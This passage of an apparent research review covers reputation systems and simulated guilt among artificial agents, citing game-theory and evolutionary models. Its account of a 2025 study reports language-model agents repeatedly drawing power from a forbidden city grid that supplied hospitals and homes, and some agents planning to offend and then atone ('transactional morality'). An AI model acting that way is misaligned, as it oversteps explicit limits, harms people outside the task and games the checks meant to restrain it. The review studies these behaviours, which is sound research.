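Most models also defected in 50–100% of first rounds in the public goods game and one other, before anyone had a record. The two versions of Gemini were the exceptions, and they earned the least of all the models under both kinds of reputation. This is weak evidence because payoffs varied widely between games, but it fits the pattern of nice agents losing to partners that move on.

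The researchers then simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. Average payoffs rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation and contracts, but the method did not work for reputation. Before this selection, contracts did not protect every model equally. Claude was sometimes too generous and averaged 0.56, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated.

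### False reports

Agents in a real market can lie about each other, whereas the benchmark's records were always true. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) describes groups that conspire to give an accomplice very high ratings (ballot stuffing) or a rival very low ones (bad-mouthing). Under the condition for errors above, liars need to falsify only a quarter of assessments to remove the advantage of cooperating in the running example.

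The usual defence is to discard or discount suspicious ratings. In *WorkerRep* (2020), a design for a crowdsourcing platform, several evaluators grade each piece of work. The platform drops any grade that disagrees with the majority, and can lower the reputation of the evaluator who gave it. This works if most evaluators are honest. But *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) also considers attacks in which dishonest raters outnumber honest ones, and the same filter would then discard the honest ratings.

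The filter is also riskier where customers rate separate deals. If a seller serves nine customers well and cheats the tenth, the tenth customer's accurate complaint looks like an outlier, and punishing that customer for it would protect the seller.

### Fresh identities

A cheat can escape a bad record, just as it can escape a ban, by returning under a new name, which researchers call whitewashing. It can also run many identities at once and have them praise each other. Nowak and Sigmund found that, where indirect reciprocity works at all, selection favours discriminators that think well of unknown partners. Both tricks undermine this trust in strangers, because a cheat that can take new names at will can always appear as an unknown partner.

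If cheats can change their names, agents can respond by distrusting newcomers until they "pay their dues". *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this distrust an inherent social cost. Suppose a newcomer gets no help until it has helped someone else. A cheat that saves 1 by defecting and then changes its name loses help worth 2, so it loses more than it gains. An honest newcomer also loses help worth 2, but only once.

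*WorkerRep* combines low-paid starter tasks with an entry fee, and how much of the fee workers get back when they leave depends on their reputation. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) recommends linking each account to a unique real-world identifier, but warns that reputation systems can threaten privacy.

### Good conduct before a large betrayal

An agent can also earn a good record honestly, then cheat on one large transaction and leave the market at once, which *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) calls "sudden exit". If the agent expected 20 more deals worth 1 each, it comes out ahead with any betrayal that gains more than 20, even if everyone hears about it. Newcomers' dues do little to prevent this, since the agent has already paid them.

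A cheat doesn't need to leave if the system counts every deal equally. An agent that honestly completes 99 deals worth 1 each and cheats on one worth 100 has a 99% record, but it would score just under 50% if the system weighted ratings by value. The leading eight have a similar weakness, because they let an agent regain a good reputation with a single good deed. That is reasonable when every act has the same stakes, but when stakes vary, a cheat could make up for a large theft with a small favour.

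Weighted ratings can't protect the victim when an agent cheats and then leaves. One system reviewed in *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* therefore limits the value of each transaction. To deter this kind of cheating, the limit has to keep the gain from it below what the agent would earn by staying, so an agent that would earn 20 from its remaining deals could handle less than 20 at a time. Honest agents with little left to earn would then have to split large deals into instalments or put down a deposit.

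## What does guilt do, and how has it been simulated?

Reputation gives an agent no reason to be honest when nobody will learn that it cheated, or when it is about to leave the market. Many people keep their promises even then, partly because they would feel guilty if they didn't. Simulated guilt is meant to restrain artificial agents in a similar way.

### Guilt, shame and fear of punishment

People feel guilty about something they have done, while those who feel shame think badly of themselves as a whole. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, chose guilt for their robots partly for this reason, because condemning a single act leaves room to do better next time. Fear of punishment concerns what others might do, and it shrinks as the chance of detection falls. A cheat who is sure to escape may still feel guilty.

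Guilt can change behaviour before and after a wrongful act. People who expect to feel guilty about cheating have a reason not to do it. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* (2013) reviews evidence that people prone to guilt were less likely to lie for money or in business negotiations, though they may also differ from other people in other ways.

Guilt prompts people to make amends after they have done wrong. *The social function of the feeling and expression of guilt* (2020) reports an experiment in which players who divided 15 coins with a partner gave away more the guiltier they felt. Cryder, Springer and Morewedge (2012), in *Guilty Feelings, Targeted Actions*, found in five experiments that guilt leads people to correct the particular wrong they have done rather than simply making them more generous.

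In 2003 the psychologists Ketelaar and Au tested whether guilt changes how people play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants played 40 rounds, which showed who tended to cooperate. Some then wrote about an event that had made them feel guilty, while others described an ordinary day, and everyone played another 40 rounds. *Exploring the impact of positive and negative emotions on cooperative behaviour* (Kjell and Thompson, 2013) reports that the guilt essay raised cooperation among people who had been uncooperative but not among those who already cooperated. The effect lasted for only the first ten rounds. In a second study, people who felt guilty about their own lack of cooperation in the experiment were more cooperative a week later.

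Kjell and Thompson ran a similar test with 95 students, who wrote an essay and then played ten rounds against a tit-for-tat program. The guilt essay made no overall difference to cooperation. Kjell and Thompson suggest that the students were still trying out the game, or realised that their guilt was unrelated to it. They also suggest that the earlier studies may have overstated the effect. Guilt about the game itself seems more likely to increase cooperation than unrelated guilt, and a designer can choose exactly which acts trigger an artificial agent's guilt.

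Other experiments that Kjell and Thompson review suggest that guilt differs from other unpleasant emotions. Essays about guilt made selfish participants more generous, while essays about shame had no significant effect. Essays about fear, though not specifically fear of punishment, made cooperative participants less cooperative. Later work found that shame could increase cooperation when it came from the situation at hand.

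### Why guilt could benefit the person who feels it

The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that natural selection could favour guilt in a species whose members help each other in return for help. A cheat who is found out may lose all future help from that partner, and guilt leads the cheat to make amends and keep the relationship. In the donation game, a player gains 1 by cheating but loses 10 if this drives away a partner who would have cooperated for ten more rounds. The cheat should therefore be willing to give up anything less than 10 to save the relationship.

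Guilt could also end the cycle of retaliation that follows when one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident. If the offender accepts one defection in return without retaliating, both go back to cooperating, and each loses only 1 point in total from the accident.

The economist Robert Frank made a related argument in *Passions within Reason* (1988). *Moral emotions as determinants of third-party punishment* summarises his view that moral emotions are commitment devices, which make people give up an immediate gain for a more rewarding long-term strategy. Frank also thought that others can often recognise people with these emotions, for instance because blushing is hard to fake, and prefer them as partners. Gauthier's constrained maximisers also benefit from being recognised.

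Shore and Parkinson, in *Interpersonal effects of strategic and spontaneous guilt communication in trust games*, found that people reacted less harshly to broken trust when the offender expressed guilt, but that this helped less if they thought the offender was expressing it strategically. Any program can print an apology, so an artificial agent's partners would need better evidence of guilt than its words.

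### How large must the guilt cost be?

Let g now stand for a guilt cost that an agent incurs when it defects against a cooperator. Its temptation payoff falls from T to T − g, so cheating a cooperator stops paying when T − g is less than R, or

g > T − R.

In the donation game, T is b and R is b − c, so g must exceed c, which is 1 in the running example. Unlike a fine, g does not have to be raised to make up for undetected cheating, because guilt applies whether or not others detect the cheating, as long as the agent recognises that it cheated.

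The agent now evaluates its options as follows.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 − g | 0 |

With g above 1, the agent does best to match its partner's move. If it doesn't know that move but thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p − 1 from cooperating and p(2 − g) from defecting, so cooperating is better when p > 1/g. An agent whose guilt g is 1.25 cooperates only if it is more than 80% sure its partner will, while an agent whose guilt is 4 needs to be only more than 25% sure.

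A large guilt cost can therefore make an agent easier to exploit. If 30% of strangers cooperate, an agent with a guilt cost of 4 will cooperate with all of them and lose an average of 0.4 per encounter. The guilt cost makes this risk worthwhile to the agent, but its owner bears the loss.

The effect of guilt also depends on what triggers it. If every defection triggers guilt, including defection against cheats, the 0 in the table becomes −g. If g is above 1, the agent then does better by cooperating whatever its partner does, so it becomes an unconditional cooperator.

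### Guilt about disappointing someone

So far the guilt cost has depended only on the players' moves. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, made it depend on what the other player expected. Their work belongs to psychological game theory, in which players care about beliefs as well as outcomes. An agent lets its partner down if its choice leaves the partner with less than the partner expected before the game. The agent then tries to maximise

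own payoff − θ × amount by which it let the partner down,

where θ measures its sensitivity to guilt. The amount leaves out any disappointment that the agent could not have prevented.

Suppose a partner cooperates and expects the agent to do the same. The partner expects to earn b − c but gets −c if the agent defects, so the agent has let it down by b. Defecting saves the agent c and brings guilt of θb, so the agent does better to cooperate if θ > c/b. With b = 2 and c = 1, θ must exceed one half. The ratio c/b also set how likely players must be to meet again and how much they must know about each other's records.

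The guilt shrinks if the partner expects less. If the partner sees only a 50% chance of cooperation, defection lets it down by 1 instead of 2, so θ must exceed 1 to prevent cheating. If both players expect defection, neither disappoints the other by defecting. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove more generally that in games where everyone moves at once and chance plays no part, any stable outcome in which players choose definite moves remains stable when they also feel guilt. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one such outcome, so guilt makes cooperation possible but cannot get mutually suspicious agents to start cooperating.

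An exploiter could also take advantage of the formula, because it counts a partner's disappointment even if the partner is cheating. Suppose a defector convinces the agent that the defector expects its help. Refusing would let the defector down by 2, so an agent with θ above one half will help, even though it knows it will get nothing back. A designer who uses this kind of guilt should count only expectations that the partner has earned, for example by keeping its side of the agreement.

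Battigalli and Dufwenberg also describe agents that dislike being blamed. In their example, Ann and Bob can each steal 2 dollars from Cleo, who will see only that her money is gone. If θ is between 1 and 2, they can both be expected to abstain when they care about how much they let Cleo down. When they care only about how much she blames them, at least one of them will steal, because she cannot be sure who did it. Guilt based on blame therefore fails, as reputation does, when the victim cannot tell who harmed her.

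### Guilt as distance from a moral ideal

Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor (2013), in *Moral Guilt*, measured guilt against the agent's own moral standard, so that it does not depend on anyone's expectations. Their simulated agents work as follows:

1. The agent gives each possible outcome of the game a moral score.
2. Its guilt is the best score it could have achieved, given its partner's move, minus the score of what actually happened.
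3. It multiplies this guilt by its guilt aversion, k, and subtracts the result from its payoff.
4. It keeps a record of how often each partner has cooperated, assumes the partner will keep cooperating at that rate, and chooses the move with the higher expected value.

The researchers compared two moral standards, using the donation game's payoffs with 1 added to each. One standard, based on the work of the economist John Harsanyi, scores an outcome by the sum of the two players' payoffs. The other, based on the philosopher John Rawls, scores it by the payoff of the player who does worse. The table shows the guilt each standard produces.

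| Outcome | Agent's payoff | Guilt, sum of payoffs | Guilt, worse-off player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the agent defects | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the sum standard, defecting always gains 1 and brings guilt of 1. An agent whose guilt aversion, k, is below 1 therefore defects, and one with k above 1 cooperates, whatever it has learned about its partner. In the simulation, the agents with less guilt aversion exploited those with more, which earned 0 in every round against them.

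Under the worse-off standard, an agent feels guilty for exploiting a cooperator, but also for being exploited, since it is then the worse-off player. It cooperates if its partner has cooperated in more than (1 + k)/(3k) of their past rounds, which is half of them when k = 2. However large k is, the agent won't cooperate with a partner that has cooperated less than a third of the time.

Agents with strong guilt aversion earned more on average under this standard than agents with none. Gaudou and colleagues conclude that Rawls's values are the ones that would emerge through evolution, but their simulation did not include selection. It also favoured guilt-averse agents, because it had one agent for each level of k from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. Only five of the 101 agents had a k below one half, low enough to exploit even a partner that always cooperates.

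The comparison does support the narrower claim that an agent can feel guilt without becoming a victim if it counts its own losses as morally important, but not if it cares only about the total.

### A robot that loses its weapons

Arkin and colleagues designed an "ethical adaptor" that uses guilt to restrict what a military robot can do after it has caused harm. They stress that the robot feels nothing, and that "guilt" is only a number that changes its behaviour. They tested the adaptor in simulation, with values they chose arbitrarily.

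Before firing, the robot estimates the harm it will cause. Afterwards, it compares the estimate with reports from its sensors and from people on the ground. Each noncombatant killed adds 1 point of guilt. If noncombatant casualties exceed what the target's military importance allows, they add 50 points for each level by which the robot underestimated them, and excessive damage to buildings adds 25. The robot multiplies the total by 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. Criticism from its operators can also add guilt.

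In one test, an unmanned helicopter on a mission of medium importance bombed an enemy unit, expecting no harm to civilians. The bomb killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a building. The robot's guilt rose by

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

The robot loses access to each class of weapon at a set guilt level, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. With its guilt at 57.75, the robot could no longer use its bombs, so it attacked the next target with missiles. The missiles killed more noncombatants, which raised its guilt to the maximum of 100 and disabled every weapon, but the robot could still do reconnaissance. Its guilt cannot fall during a mission, but an operator can override the restrictions by explicitly accepting responsibility.

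The adaptor does not factor future guilt into the robot's decision whether to fire, so it has no deterrent effect, and it does not repair any harm. Like a ban, it limits further damage from an agent whose judgement has proved unreliable. A trading program could similarly be barred from large deals after breaking small ones. The discount for important missions would be a mistake there, because it would halve the guilt for cheating when the stakes were highest.

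### A guilt signal for language models

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave simulated guilt to language-model agents built on models that are now old. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns, losing 1 unit of power each turn. In the scarce version, each started with 10 units and needed 2.5 more. A shared battery held 10 units, exactly enough for all four. An agent could also take 10 units at a time from a city grid. The prompt included a warning that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that using it was forbidden because it harmed people.

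Without a guilt system, the 11 models differed widely from one another in behavior. In the scarce version, four copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash used the grid an average of 36 times per game, while four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku used it 0.1 times. Only 45% of the Claude agents survived, although all could have survived by sharing the battery equally.

The researchers then gave two of the worst offenders, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B, a system with the following parts:

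1. Using the grid raises a guilt variable, called "cortisol", by 10, its maximum. It then falls by 1 each turn.
2. While the variable is above a threshold, which lasts about three turns, the agent's next prompts include a statement that it feels strong guilt and an impulse to put its mistake right.
3. A satisfaction variable, called "endorphin", rises by 8 when an agent gives power to another or receives it, and by 5 when it is at the table where agents meet. A high level adds a statement that the agent feels satisfied and connected to the group.
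4. In one version, the agent also keeps a written memory of each offence and the guilt that followed.

For comparison, other agents had no variables, but their prompts told them from the start that they would feel guilty after using the grid and satisfied after sharing power. The table shows how often the four agents together used the grid, averaged over ten games. In the plentiful version, they started with 30 units each and needed no more.

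| | Gemini, scarce | Gemini, plentiful | Qwen, scarce | Qwen, plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 36.0 | 24.7 | 31.3 | 19.7 |
| Satisfaction only | 33.1 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 4.3 |
| Guilt only | 8.8 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Guilt and satisfaction | 8.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Guilt, satisfaction and memory | 5.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Told in advance | 8.5 | 2.7 | 20.8 | 1.8 |

Guilt alone cut Gemini's offences by about three quarters, while satisfaction alone hardly changed its behaviour. For Qwen, satisfaction alone also helped, especially when power was plentiful.

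The system worked mainly by preventing repeat offences. In the scarce version, the Qwen agents with memory used the grid 3.9 times per game, or about once per agent, and a single use gave an agent more than enough power to survive. This fits the design, since the signal arrives only after an offence and cannot deter the first one.

Guilty agents also apologised, called meetings and gave one another power. Mohammadi and Yavari point out that nobody had instructed them to, but the guilt message did mention an impulse to put things right. The agents compensated the wrong victims. The people who had lost their electricity got nothing, and the agents had no way in the game to return it. *The Role of Guilt and Empathy on Prosocial Behavior* (2022) tests a related problem, which is that people who feel guilty may repay their victim at a third person's expense.

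### Guilt as a price

Some agents that knew about their guilt in advance planned around it. One Gemini agent decided to use the grid and then go to the meeting table, where it could relieve its guilt by giving power to another agent. Mohammadi and Yavari call this "transactional morality". They report that it never arose with the guilt variable, because agents in that setup learned of their guilt only after the offence.

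Their logs show that such planning happened, but they do not count how often. The table also gives mixed evidence that it did much harm. Only one of the four columns shows agents told in advance offending far more than those with the guilt and satisfaction variables, and in both plentiful versions the agents told in advance offended less. Surprise is also a poor basis for deterrence. Expecting guilt is what stops people from cheating, and an agent that remembers its past or learns from experience will come to expect it too.

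A guilt penalty of fixed size deters cheating only when the gain is smaller than the penalty. An agent with a penalty of g = 3 will not cheat to gain 1, but it will cheat to gain 10, because it still comes out 7 ahead after subtracting guilt. If it can clear its guilt with a gesture that lowers its payoff by 1, the penalty falls to 1. Likewise, an owner who can escape a long ban by paying a small fee to re-enter the market faces a penalty only as large as the fee.

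Guilt that grows with the victim's loss avoids part of this problem. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula, θ must exceed one half in the donation game whether the amounts are 2 and 1 or 2,000 and 1,000. But an agent will still do wrong if its own gain is large enough compared with the harm.

A designer can also let the agent clear its guilt only by repaying the victim's whole loss. A cheat in the donation game saves 1 and deprives its partner of 2. If it has to pay back 2, it ends up 1 worse off than if it had cooperated. Since b is always greater than c, the agent always repays more than it saved by cheating. Planning to cheat and then atone is therefore unprofitable, provided the agent cannot avoid repaying.

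If no gain should justify an act, the guilt assigned to it must be infinite. Arkin and colleagues assigned infinite guilt to deaths among friendly forces, any one of which disables all the robot's weapons. For an agent that weighs guilt before it acts, infinite guilt works the same way as an ethical constraint.

### Who would install guilt in an exploiter?

Guilt restrains only the agent that has it. In the swap that opened the discussion, the seller already delivers what it promises, so making it feel guilty for cheating would not change its behavior or the buyer's. Guilt would protect the seller only if someone built it into the buyer.

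None of the three implementations tested this. Gaudou and colleagues paired agents with different levels of guilt, but an agent's guilt altered only its own choices. In Mohammadi and Yavari's games, all four agents had the same guilt system, so the results do not show how a guilty agent would fare among agents that used the grid freely.

The buyer's owner has little reason to install guilt, at least while nobody else can see whether the agent has it. Suppose two owners each decide whether to give their agent guilt strong enough to make it cooperate with everyone. The owners are then playing a donation game themselves, and each does better by leaving guilt out.

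Guilt could still benefit an owner if it helped the agent attract better partners or keep the ones it had. *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* (Emotion Researcher) reviews models of when guilt benefits the individual who has it, and *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025) examines whether guilt can spread through a population.

Otherwise, someone other than the owner has to require guilt. A company that trains a model for many customers could build guilt into the model, but a customer might be able to remove the guilt with further training or a line in the prompt. A line in the prompt made one of Huynh and colleagues' models almost stop contributing.

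A marketplace could instead admit only agents with an approved guilt system. It would have to inspect each program and then make sure the owner did not replace it or tell it to ignore its guilt. This could be easier than watching every deal for cheating, but the marketplace would need the same power over its members that it would need to fine or exclude them.

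## When can agents with guilt survive among agents without it?

An owner who gives an agent guilt takes a risk, because rivals may exploit the agent and then replace it. Researchers study this risk with evolutionary models in which agents with and without guilt play one another. In these models, guilt reduces an agent's payoff, and the agent can make up the loss only if guilt leads its partners to treat it better.

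### Guilt that ignores the partner

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017), each agent has a counter that starts at zero and rises by 1 whenever the agent does something it considers wrong. When the counter reaches the agent's threshold, G, the agent relieves its guilt by giving up an amount γ of its payoff, which lowers the counter by 1. This loss represents a sincere apology or self-punishment, and the partner receives none of it.

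Most of the analysis uses two extreme thresholds. An agent with a G of zero incurs guilt after its first defection, while one with an infinite G never does. The agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds. Some guilty agents defect in the first round, lose γ, then reform and cooperate from then on. Others are unrepentant and keep defecting, losing γ every time. Both types compete with unconditional cooperators and with defectors that have no guilt.

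When any defection triggered guilt, defectors took over the population at every value of γ, the payoff lost to guilt. For example, suppose a reformer meets a defector in the donation game and γ is 1. Both defect in the first round and gain nothing, but the reformer loses 1 to guilt. It then cooperates for nine rounds, losing 1 each time, so it finishes on −10 and the defector on 18. Two reformers who meet finish on 8 each, because they gain 9 from cooperating and lose 1 to guilt. A defector therefore scores higher than a reformer against either kind of partner, with 18 instead of 8 against a reformer and 0 instead of −10 against a defector.

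An agent that feels guilt after every defection is close to an unconditional cooperator. When γ equals c, the two earn the same from any given partner.

The result changed when an agent incurred guilt only if its partner had cooperated or had shown guilt for its own defection. Two reformers then see each other pay, and cooperate from the second round as before. Against a defector that pays nothing, however, a reformer incurs no guilt and keeps defecting, so both earn 0. With Ω rounds, Pereira and colleagues found that reformers have the advantage over both defectors and unrepentant agents if

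c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c).

In ten rounds of the donation game, the guilt penalty γ must lie between 1 and 9. Above 9, guilt cancels everything two reformers gain by cooperating with each other. Below 1, an unrepentant agent can absorb the penalty in every round while it exploits reformers, which respond to the penalty as if the agent had reformed.

### Paying to read the partner

An agent that responds to its partner's guilt has to detect it, which takes effort. In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, published in the Journal of the Royal Society Interface in July 2025, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han therefore added a social cost, γs, for showing guilt and observing it in others. They called guilt that depends on the partner social, and guilt that doesn't non-social. Six strategies compete:

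- Unconditional cooperators always cooperate.
- Defectors always defect and never incur guilt.
- Non-social reformers defect once, pay γ and then cooperate with anyone.
- Non-social unrepentant agents defect in every round and pay γ each time.
- Social reformers defect once, then pay γ and start cooperating unless the partner is a defector without guilt.
- Social unrepentant agents always defect, and pay γ for it unless the partner is a defector without guilt.

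The model excludes guilt-prone agents that cooperate from the start. Its agents never make mistakes, so these guilt-prone agents would never do wrong and would earn the same as unconditional cooperators.

A social reformer loses γs once in a game with a partner that cooperates or shows guilt, but in all ten rounds against a defector. The table shows the total payoff of the agent on the left over ten rounds of the donation game when γ is 1 and γs is 0.1.

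| | Unconditional cooperator | Defector | Non-social reformer | Social reformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 10 | −10 | 8 | 8 |
| Defector | 20 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Non-social reformer | 10 | −10 | 8 | 8 |
| Social reformer | 9.9 | −1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Social guilt reduces an agent's loss against a defector from 10 to 1, and the agent loses that 1 by checking for guilt that the defector doesn't have.

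The payoff matrix in the 2025 article appears to contain misprints. It subtracts γs from the payoff of non-social reformers, which would remove their stated advantage over social reformers. It also gives social reformers the payoff from nine rounds of mutual cooperation with unrepentant agents, even though unrepentant agents never cooperate. The table above therefore follows the matrix in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt in Structured Populations* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), which has neither problem and leads to the conditions stated in the 2025 article.

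### Which strategies spread

Agents in the model switch strategies by imitation. An agent A compares its average payoff per round, f_A, with that of another agent, f_B, and copies B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

This formula is called the Fermi function. The number β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying, and the researchers set it to 1. If B earns the same as A, A copies B half the time. If B earns 1 more per round, the probability rises to 73%, and if B earns 1 less, it falls to 27%. Better strategies therefore tend to spread, but a worse one sometimes takes over by luck, especially in a small population.

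Imitation alone would eventually leave everyone with the same strategy, so agents also switch to a random strategy now and then. The researchers assumed that this happens rarely enough for each new strategy to take over or die out before the next one appears. The population therefore nearly always has a single strategy, and the question is which strategies can invade which others.

They used a test called risk dominance to answer it. Strategy A risk-dominates strategy B if A earns more in a population split evenly between them. In a large population, a single A among Bs is then more likely to take over than a single B among As.

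With the payoffs in the table, social reformers earn an average of 3.45 when the population is split evenly between them and defectors, while the defectors earn 0, so social reformers are risk-dominant. When non-social reformers are evenly split with defectors, they earn −1 and the defectors earn 9.

### How strong must social guilt be?

The same test gives the range of guilt costs that works. In ten rounds of the donation game, a social reformer earns 9 − γ − γs with its own kind and −10γs with a defector. A defector earns 0 with either. Social reformers are therefore risk-dominant if (9 − γ − γs) − 10γs is above 0, or

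γ + 11γs < 9.

Unrepentant agents with non-social guilt are harder to keep out, because they show guilt and so get nine rounds of cooperation from a social reformer. The reformer finishes on −9 − γ − γs. The unrepentant agent gets 18 − 10γ from the reformer and −10γ from its own kind. Adding up the payoffs on each side, reformers are risk-dominant if

−2γ − 2γs > 18 − 20γ,

which simplifies to

9γ − γs > 9.

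Unrepentant agents with social guilt also lose γs, so they are easier to keep out. Social reformers risk-dominate them if γ + γs is above 1.

γ must be between about 1.01 and 7.9 if γs is 0.1, and between about 1.06 and 3.5 if γs is 0.5. The article gives 9/11, or about 0.82, as the upper bound on γs, but this bound comes from the condition for defectors alone. Both conditions can hold together only if γs is below 0.72.

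Social guilt may not be common even when the conditions are met, because risk dominance shows only which of two takeovers is more likely, and both may be very unlikely. In a population of 100 with γ at 1.5, social reformers prevailed 51% of the time when reading others did not reduce their payoff (γs = 0). This fell to 24% when γs was 0.1 and to almost nothing when it was 0.5, although all three cases meet the conditions.

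Social reformers earn less than defectors when they are rare, because they give up some of their payoff to look for guilt and hardly ever find it. With γ at 1.5, they start to earn more than defectors at 12% of the population if γs is 0.1, but only at 42% if γs is 0.5. Chance will rarely produce such a large group. As with Gauthier's constrained maximisers, it is much easier to explain how an established group survives than how the first few do.

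### Why stronger guilt lets defectors back in

When everyone can meet everyone else, social guilt and cooperation both peak at a guilt cost γ close to c, the cost of cooperating. Guilt costs of 1.1 and 5 both satisfy the conditions, but a designer who chooses 5 to be safe may get less cooperation.

The reason is that unconditional cooperators can earn more than social reformers. A social reformer saves 1 by defecting in the first round but then loses γ + γs, so in any mixture of the two strategies, an unconditional cooperator earns γ + γs − 1 more. When γs is zero, the two earn the same if γ is 1, but the unconditional cooperator earns 3 more over ten rounds if γ is 4. In that case, unconditional cooperators gradually replace the social reformers, which could have resisted defectors. Defectors then take 20 from each unconditional cooperator they meet and soon replace them too.

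Stronger guilt also slows the recovery. Reformers can retake a population of defectors only through what they earn from each other, and a higher γ reduces those earnings. But if γ is below c, unrepentant agents exploit the reformers. A γ slightly above c avoids both problems as far as possible.

Pereira and colleagues found the same pattern without a social cost. With b at 2, reformers were the most common strategy only when γ was between about 1 and 1.5, although they were risk-dominant against defectors for γ up to 9. With b at 4, they were the most common when γ was between about 1 and 5. With b at 2 and γ at 1.1, the population consisted of reformers 67% of the time and defectors 30% of the time.

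Non-social guilt gives defectors another way back. When everyone is a reformer, paying to check a partner's guilt brings no benefit, so a non-social reformer earns γs more than a social one. The population can therefore pass through a cycle:

1. Social reformers replace defectors.
2. Non-social reformers, which save the cost of checking, replace social reformers.
3. Defectors exploit the non-social reformers and replace them.

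Nowak and Sigmund's simulations of reputation cycled for a similar reason. When there are no cheats, generous agents earn at least as much as cautious ones.

Agents with guilt are harder to replace when their guilt threshold is higher. Pereira and colleagues also tested agents with thresholds (G) from 1 to 9, which defect G + 1 times before they reform. These agents did well across a wide range of thresholds. Their payoffs show that, in ten rounds of the donation game, reformers risk-dominate unconditional cooperators if γ is below 1 + G, and defectors if γ is below 9 − G. With a G of 1, reformers therefore risk-dominate both for any γ between 1 and 2.

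They gain this protection by exploiting unconditional cooperators for an extra round. Danielson's reciprocal cooperators got their advantage the same way, and the same moral objection applies. Each increase in the threshold also delays cooperation between reformers by a round, so Pereira and colleagues recommend the lowest threshold at which reformers are nearly as common as they can be.

### Shelter among neighbours

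In the results so far, every agent could meet every other. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* also placed the agents on networks, where each one played only with its neighbours, added up its payoffs and compared its total with that of one neighbour chosen at random.

One network was a square lattice of 900 agents, each with four neighbours. The others were scale-free networks of 1,000 agents, in which a few hubs have very many links and most agents have few. The researchers built these by adding agents one at a time, with each new agent more likely to link to agents that already had many links. Agents had four links on average, as on the lattice. Each simulation ran for a million steps, and the researchers averaged the results over the last 100,000.

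On the lattice with b at 2, social reformers dominated when γ was between about 1 and 8, provided γs was 0 or 0.1. They therefore dominated across the whole range that the conditions allow, not only near c. With b at 4, unconditional cooperators dominated over a wide range of costs, and social reformers dominated when γ was high. Some non-social reformers also survived when γs was between 0.1 and 1 and γ was intermediate, although they had never survived when everyone could meet everyone.

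The agents with guilt survived by forming clusters. Suppose a block of non-social reformers with a γ of 1 has a straight border with a block of defectors. A reformer on the border has three reformers and one defector as neighbours, while the defector opposite has one reformer and three defectors. If b is 4, two reformers playing each other for ten rounds earn 26 each, while a defector playing a reformer earns 36 and the reformer loses 10. The border reformer therefore earns 3 × 26 − 10 = 68 in total and the defector earns 36, so the defector is likely to copy the reformer and the cluster grows. If b is 2, the reformer earns 14 and the defector 18, so the cluster tends to shrink.

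The border between reformers and defectors is rarely straight, so a defector sometimes touches two reformers. When b is 4, that defector earns 72, slightly more than the reformer's 68. Reformers and defectors can therefore coexist for a long time, with clusters growing in some places and shrinking in others.

Scale-free networks gave similar results to the lattice when b was 2. When b was 4, they produced more cooperation, mainly because non-social reformers became common at nearly all guilt and social costs. Earlier work found that cooperators on such networks form clusters around hubs. A hub plays with many neighbours, so a cooperating hub surrounded by cooperators has a high total payoff, and its neighbours tend to copy it.

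Much of this protection comes from the network and would exist without guilt. Unconditional cooperators who border defectors are protected in the same way. When b is 4, the cooperator at the border earns 80 and the defector 40. Some of the graphs show how much cooperation scale-free networks produce by themselves, and only the cooperation above that level can be due to guilt.

It's also unclear how many artificial agents will have fixed neighbours. Delivery robots that share a few streets might, but a trading program that can contact any seller online is closer to the population where everyone meets everyone, in which non-social guilt died out. A designer could create clusters by restricting which agents deal with each other, but the agents would then lose profitable deals with outsiders.

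The starting point matters too. Each agent began with one of the six strategies at random, so about two thirds had some form of guilt from the start. Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* points out that the simulations tested whether guilt could survive and spread once introduced, not how it might first appear.

### Accidents and apologies

Neither guilt model includes accidents, so neither tests whether guilt can repair a relationship after a mistake. Without accidents, every reformer also starts by deliberately cheating a partner that may have intended to cooperate, which seems odd.

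In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) model agents who sometimes make the wrong move by accident. The agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the donation game's payoffs, each raised by 1, so both earn 2 per round if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. In most of the results, each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, and each round has a 95% chance of being followed by another, so games last 20 rounds on average.

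The grim trigger strategy cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game. It resists defectors well, but a single accidental defection permanently ends cooperation between two agents that use it. A guilt-prone agent plays the same way, except that it apologises after an accidental defection and forgives a partner that apologises. A faker, which always defects and apologises each time, can exploit this forgiveness.

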